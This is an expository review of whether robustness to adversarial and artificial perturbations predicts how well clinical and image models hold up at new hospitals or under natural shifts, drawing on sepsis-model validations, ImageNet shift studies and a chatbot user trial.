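To see why, take a new patient whom the model gets wrong. The paired development patient has a wrong answer within ε, so a perfect adversarial test would count that patient as a failure. Every error at the new hospital therefore corresponds to a different failure in the development data. In symbols, for a development patient x and a new patient x′ who share the correct answer y,

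1[f(x′) ≠ y] ≤ 1[f(z) ≠ y for some z within ε of x]

Averaged over all pairs, the left side is the error rate at the new hospital and the right side is the worst-case error rate.

*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proves that the bound is exact, meaning that the worst-case error rate at ε equals the highest error rate over all populations that a tester could pair in this way. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves a similar equivalence.

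The pairing of new patients with similar development patients has to use each development patient equally often. Otherwise, the error rate on new patients could exceed the worst-case rate on development patients. Suppose that for 10 of 100 development patients, the model gives a wrong answer for some input within ε of the patient's data, so the worst-case error rate is 10%. If all the patients at a specialist clinic closely resemble one of those ten, the model could get every one of them wrong.

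The distance limit also has to hold for every pair, not just on average. If 95% of the new patients are identical to their partners and the other 5% are 20ε away, the average distance is ε, but the guarantee doesn't cover the 5%. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that protection against every population within an average distance of ε is a stricter requirement than adversarial robustness.

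If a share u of the new patients has no partner, the upper bound on the error rate rises to the worst-case rate plus u, because the model might get all the unpaired patients wrong. With a worst-case rate of 10% and 15% of patients unpaired, the bound is 25%. The tester rarely knows the worst-case rate either, since an attack may miss failures. A certificate from randomized smoothing avoids that problem, but the hospital would still have to show that its patients can be paired.

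### A shortcut that noise can't reveal

Suppose a model flags a patient for sepsis whenever a doctor has ordered a lactate test, whatever the result. At hospital A, doctors order the test for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of other patients. At hospital B, they order it for every patient. Each hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| septic patients flagged | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
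| other patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| accuracy | 89% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.50 |

At hospital A, noise in the lactate values never changes the model's predictions, so the flip rate is zero. An attack on those values fails at any budget, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, at 89%. At hospital B, the model is useless because it flags every patient.

The guarantee doesn't apply because most patients at hospital B have no partner at hospital A. Hospital B has 100 septic patients with a lactate result and hospital A has 80, so 20 have no partner. Among the other patients, hospital B has 900 with a result and hospital A has 90, so 810 have no partner. Together, these make up 83% of hospital B's patients. The limit on the error rate is therefore 11% + 83% = 94%, and the actual rate is 90%.

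A perturbation test could find this shortcut, but only if the tester already suspects it. The tester would add a lactate order to the record of a patient who didn't have one. Ordering a lactate test doesn't cause sepsis, so the change is valid. If each perturbation set contains the record with and without the order, one of the two answers is always wrong, and robust accuracy falls to 0%.

Real models can learn similar shortcuts, because an order for lactate often means that a doctor already suspects sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that a model's overall performance, which includes information from clinicians' responses, doesn't show how well it works without that information. It recommends checking how well a model works before clinicians recognise the illness, when an alert would be most useful.

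A model's dependence on its inputs can look different from one group of patients to another even without such a shortcut. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) tested a model that predicts complications from blood tests by leaving out age, sex, both, or the method for filling in missing laboratory values. On internal test data, where the full model had an AUC of 0.740, these omissions changed the AUC by less than 0.005. They had larger effects in two outside groups of patients. Leaving out an input is a cruder change than perturbing it, but an input that seems unimportant in one dataset can matter in another.

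### How to separate robustness from accuracy

The largest comparison of artificial and natural changes used photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered the images with noise, blur, simulated fog or PGD attacks. Others used unaltered images from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce a standard test.

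A model that is more accurate on the standard test usually does better on new images too, whether or not its developers tried to make it robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how much better a model does than its ordinary accuracy would predict:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Here β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy typically reach under the shift. The researchers estimated it by fitting a line to 78 models trained without any robustness method. On ImageNetV2, the line predicted these models' accuracy almost perfectly.

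A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in accuracy under the shift compared with the same model before the robustness method. An invented example with three sepsis models shows why a hospital needs both. Suppose accuracy at hospital B is typically 1.2 times accuracy at hospital A, minus 26 points:

| Model | Hospital A | Hospital B | Typical at B | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
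|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 85% | 76% | 76% | 0 | – |
| trained with added noise | 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 | +6 |
| adversarially trained | 80% | 73% | 70% | +3 | −3 |

The model trained with noise is the best choice for hospital B, but only because it is more accurate everywhere. The adversarially trained model loses less accuracy than expected when used at hospital B, but it would still make more errors there than the original model.

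Taori and colleagues found that artificial tests barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar changes, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models.

Adversarially trained models did better than expected on neighbouring frames of the same video, by an average of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, so the matching guarantee gives reason to expect some transfer to this kind of natural change. But relative robustness was negative on average (−8.5 and −0.7 points) because adversarial training had reduced the models' ordinary accuracy so much.

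Another exception was an adversarially trained model that was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart on paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of familiar objects. Training on far more data also helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

The weak correlations are for averages over many artificial changes, so a particular change could still be informative. Brightness changes and blur predicted performance on new image collections better than most other changes did, although training on them didn't make models much more robust to those collections. For text, Taori and colleagues cite Belinkov and Bisk, who found limited transfer between artificial and natural one-word substitutions. All this evidence dates from 2020 or earlier, and none of it comes from clinical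 records.

### Can adversarial training make transfer worse?

Adversarial training can make a model rely more on features that stop working at a new hospital. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explained why with a linear model. Its inputs are "core" features, which determine the answer, and "spurious" features, which merely go along with the core features in the training data. They showed that adversarial training minimises

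c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ is the model's typical error on unaltered data, θ is its list of weights, c₁ ≈ 0.80 and c₂ ≈ 0.36. The size of the weights, ‖θ‖, depends on the attack. For a straight-line budget, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a limit on the largest change to any feature, it is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value at hospital A. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature makes the same predictions there as a model that puts a weight of 0.5 on each.

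| Weights (core, spurious) | Effect of a straight-line attack | Effect of a largest-change attack |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ε | ε |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71ε | ε |

Splitting the weight between the two features makes the model more robust to an attack limited by straight-line distance, because the attack has to divide its allowed change between them. But if the spurious feature is random at hospital B, half of the model's score there is noise. Splitting doesn't help against an attack limited only by the largest change to any one feature, because that attack can alter both features by the full amount.

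This changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are ten times as large as those of the core feature, a weight of 0.1 on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions, and an attack that can change each feature by at most ε can move the score by only 0.1ε. Adversarial training then favours the spurious feature because it is harder to disturb, even if it has no predictive value at another hospital.

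The same reasoning suggests a problem with budgets based on measurement error. A lactate value has measurement error, but the fact that a doctor ordered the test does not, so a tester might let the attack change only the value. Adversarial training would then tend to make the model rely less on the value and more on the order, which would make it worse at hospital B. Nobody seems to have tested this on hospital records.

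Moayeri and colleagues tested their theory on images, using 20 adversarially trained networks. In one test, they compared accuracy on objects placed in front of a typical background and a random one. The random background lowered accuracy more than it did for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained against straight-line (L2) attacks and five of the ten trained against largest-change (L∞) attacks. In the most extreme case, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network.

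The type of shift also mattered. Adversarially trained networks lost about as much accuracy as their ordinary accuracy would predict when noise and blur affected both the object and the background, but they lost more than predicted on photographs of household objects in unfamiliar positions and rooms. This partly explains why Taori and colleagues found that adversarial training helped with some natural shifts and not others.

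Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions where the tradeoff disappears. They trained a linear classifier, shifted the training data to make its task harder, and trained a second classifier on the shifted data. They compared the two classifiers on data in which the spurious feature matched the label only half the time.

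When the spurious feature was strongly linked to the answer and easier to learn than the core feature, both kinds of attack could make the second classifier worse. Largest-change attacks could improve it if the link was only moderate, or if the link was strong but the core feature was easier to learn. The experiments used two artificial features, and the researchers acknowledge that ease of learning is hard to measure in real data. A hospital would also need to know which features are spurious, and it may not find out until it has data from somewhere else.

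### Tissue images from an unseen hospital

The most favourable medical result comes from tissue images. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect tumours in images from four hospitals, then tested them on images from a fifth. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training, one based on PGD and a stronger one, TRADES. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

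| Training | Known hospitals: ordinary images | Known hospitals: under attack | New hospital: ordinary images | New hospital: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 97.5 | 0.4 | 93.6 | 0.1 |
| PGD | 95.3 | 83.3 | 91.4 | 61.0 |
| TRADES | 93.6 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 67.6 |

Robustness to attacks carried over to the new hospital, though not completely. PGD training raised accuracy under attack there from almost zero to 61.0%, which is a large benefit if someone might tamper with the images.

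But on the new hospital's ordinary images, the adversarially trained networks were two to three points less accurate than the ordinary network, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated training runs. Accuracy fell at the new hospital by 3.9 points for both the ordinary and PGD networks and by 3.1 points for the TRADES network. A buyer who chose the network with the highest robust accuracy at the known hospitals would have got the one with the lowest ordinary accuracy at the new hospital.

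Outside medicine, adversarial training reduced accuracy more. On photographs of wild animals from new locations, PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy from 44.1% to 27.5%. Accuracy under attack was 52.9% at the known locations but 4.0% at the new ones. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that results were better on the tissue images because differences between hospitals resemble small changes to pixels. They also found that visual similarity between image collections did not predict how well certified robustness carried over.

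A network can also learn to recognise the hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested how well the features of large tissue-image models could predict the type of cancer and the medical centre that supplied the sample. With nearest-neighbour prediction, only Virchow2 predicted the cancer better than the centre. If some centres see more of one cancer, a classifier built on such features could use the centre as a shortcut, and tests that make small changes to the pixels might not reveal this.

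### Does training on unrealistic attacks protect against realistic ones?

Realistic attacks are slow to run and difficult to design, so developers might prefer to train on faster, unrealistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested in three fields whether this training protects models against realistic attacks. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent against a realistic attack.

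| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on an unrealistic attack | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment of film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| news topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| botnet traffic (one of three datasets) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| malicious software | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For text, the unrealistic attack replaced single characters and the realistic one was TextFooler. Training on character replacements gave some protection against TextFooler, but much less than training on TextFooler itself. For network traffic, training on PGD gave complete protection, even though every row that PGD produced broke the rules of the data. For malware, the realistic attack altered working programs and checked that they still ran. Neither training on PGD nor training on an attack that obeyed written rules about the features helped much.

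Running the unrealistic attacks for longer didn't help. For text, the researchers trained for up to 20 rounds instead of five. For malicious software, they raised the number of altered examples from 1,500 to 6,000, and robust accuracy stayed about the same.

They explain the differences by comparing how the attacks moved each input. The realistic and unrealistic attacks moved inputs in similar directions for text and network traffic, with scores of about 0.9 and 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For malware, the score was only 0.39, and the realistic attack also moved inputs about 2,000 times as far as PGD. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because on two of the three traffic datasets the realistic attack moved inputs about four times as far as PGD and the protection was still complete.

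These results suggest that a developer should compare artificial changes with examples of real ones before training on the artificial ones. For instance, a hospital could measure how laboratory values differ between two of its sites and check whether the attack changes the same columns in the same direction.

However, "realistic" here means what an attacker could do, which may not be what patients do. Dyrmishi and colleagues classed character changes as unrealistic because a language checker caught 87.4% of them, compared with 7.31% of TextFooler's changes. For a chatbot that reads patients' messages, typing errors are more realistic than TextFooler's changes.

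### The Epic Sepsis Model at other hospitals

Epic's sepsis model shows how much performance can vary between hospitals without anyone altering the data. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

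Other hospitals obtained very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside evaluations of several Epic models and found that they generally performed worse, and less consistently, than Epic had reported. The review covered 22 studies at 34 sites with 2.3 million patients, and the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, according to TechTarget.

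Some of the variation comes from differences between patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. One possible reason is that cancer treatment and chronic disease can themselves cause abnormal blood results, which makes sepsis harder to distinguish. Adding measurement error to the records of healthier patients wouldn't reproduce that effect.

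Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. One of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but the researchers considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise. If two hospitals would label the same patient differently, the matching guarantee fails at any ε, even when the records are identical.

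The second version of Epic's model does better. Wong and colleagues found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems, but they too emphasise the large differences between institutions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 as a regression with fixed weights and version 2 as a tree ensemble trained on local data. Local training partly avoids the need for transfer between hospitals, so the better results don't show that Epic has solved the transfer problem. Version 2 also uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis, so its AUC isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

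A low score at a new hospital doesn't always mean the model has failed, because some groups of patients are harder to classify than others. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) addresses this by selecting outside patients who resemble the development population and scoring them separately from those who don't. With four of the hospitals as the outside site, ordinary validation showed a gap that many readers would attribute to a poor model, but comparing matched patients could change that conclusion.

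This is a practical counterpart to the matching guarantee, and it helps a hospital decide how to respond when the model fails. If the model fails only on unfamiliar patients, the hospital could restrict its use or retrain it on those patients. If it also fails on familiar patients, the more likely causes are different measurements, different treatment or a different definition of the outcome.

### Later years and other tables

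A change in how a hospital keeps records can make a model less accurate, even if the patients stay the same. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor et al., 2019) tested models trained on earlier years of intensive-care records on later years. All the models got worse, especially after the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008. The AUC of a random forest that predicted deaths fell by 0.29.

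The new system stored many measurements under different names, so columns the model relied on could become empty. When the researchers grouped the raw columns into clinical concepts, such as a single heart-rate feature, the fall was only 0.06. Adding noise to the old heart-rate column would not have revealed this problem, but deleting the whole column might have.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022, *Scientific Reports*) trained networks on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on patients up to 2019. The largest drop in performance was for sepsis, where the AUC fell by up to 0.090. Training methods designed to find patterns that stay stable over time did not produce more robust models than ordinary training on all the years from 2008 to 2016.

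TableShift, a 2023 benchmark by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, covers 15 prediction tasks on tables, including several from healthcare, each with a natural shift. As with the photographs, models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be more accurate on shifted data. Methods meant to improve robustness could narrow the gap between the two accuracies, but they lowered accuracy on familiar data. The gap was strongly related to changes in how common each outcome was, which no perturbation of a single patient's record can imitate.

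### Real people and simulated patients

For a medical chatbot, the largest shift may be from answering written cases to talking with people. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured this shift in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify a likely condition and decide how urgently to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

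| Who worked through the scenarios | Identified a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| the language models alone | 94.9% |
| simulated patients with the models | 60.7% |
| real people with the models | under 34.5% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. They often left out important details and did not always adopt the chatbot's correct suggestions. The models alone were right about urgency in 56.3% of cases, while the people who used them were right in fewer than 44.2%.

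Using language models to simulate patients made the tests more realistic, but the results were still much too good. The researchers concluded that neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the failures they saw with people.

The loss of about 60 points between the first and last rows is far larger than the five to nine points that Gourabathina and colleagues found when they altered the text of medical cases, though the two figures measure different things and can't be compared exactly. Most perturbation tests keep every fact the model needs and grade the model's own answer, so they don't measure the errors that arise when people omit details or ignore advice. The chatbots in this trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

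### Has anyone measured both on the same clinical models?

To answer the question directly, a study would need to measure many clinical models' robustness to perturbations at one hospital, then the same models' performance at others. No such study appears to exist for models that read health records or patients' messages. Alhamoud and colleagues come close, but they studied images and compared only three training methods.

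The nearest work on tables is by Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*. They used a noise test to choose between models that looked equally good:

1. Take 100 patients and split them into a training set and a validation set.
2. Train 100 small decision trees, each on a different random part of the training set.
3. Make many noisy copies of the validation set, keeping the correct answers unchanged.
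4. Score each tree on every copy, and record the score that a quarter of the copies fall below.
5. Choose the tree with the highest recorded score.

They used the patients left out of the group of 100 to compare this tree with the one that did best on the original validation set. One measure was how many true cases each tree would find if doctors could follow up only 10% of patients. On cervical cancer data, the tree chosen with the noise test found more cases in 60.0% of trials and the tree chosen on the original validation set found more in 26.7%, with ties in the rest. On breast tumour data, the figures were 52.0% and 20.0%.

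This is encouraging but weak evidence. The noise test did better in only 18 of 30 trials on the first dataset and worse in 8. On the second, it did better in 13 of 25 and worse in 5. If the trials were independent, splits at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% and 10% of the time. The published figures are also for the noise level that gave the largest advantage, which a hospital couldn't know in advance. That level was 0.01 standard deviations for cervical cancer and 0.2 to 0.3 for breast tumours, and too much noise sometimes made the noise test the worse method.

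More importantly, the patients left out came from the same dataset as the 100, so there was no natural shift. The experiment suggests that a noise test can help reject trees that did well by luck on a small sample. It doesn't show that the chosen tree would work better at another hospital.

To answer the question, a study would need many models as well as several hospitals. If the true correlation were 0.24, as Taori and colleagues found for altered photographs, a study of 20 models would typically give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.62. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero, researchers would need over 130 models, and more if many were near copies of each other. They would also have to control for ordinary accuracy, since a generally better model may do well on both tests.

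This is feasible for tabular models, because Simonetto and colleagues have already trained over 200 models for a single benchmark. It would be much harder for chatbots, because the trial by Bean and colleagues needed 1,298 people to test three models, which is too few to estimate a correlation.
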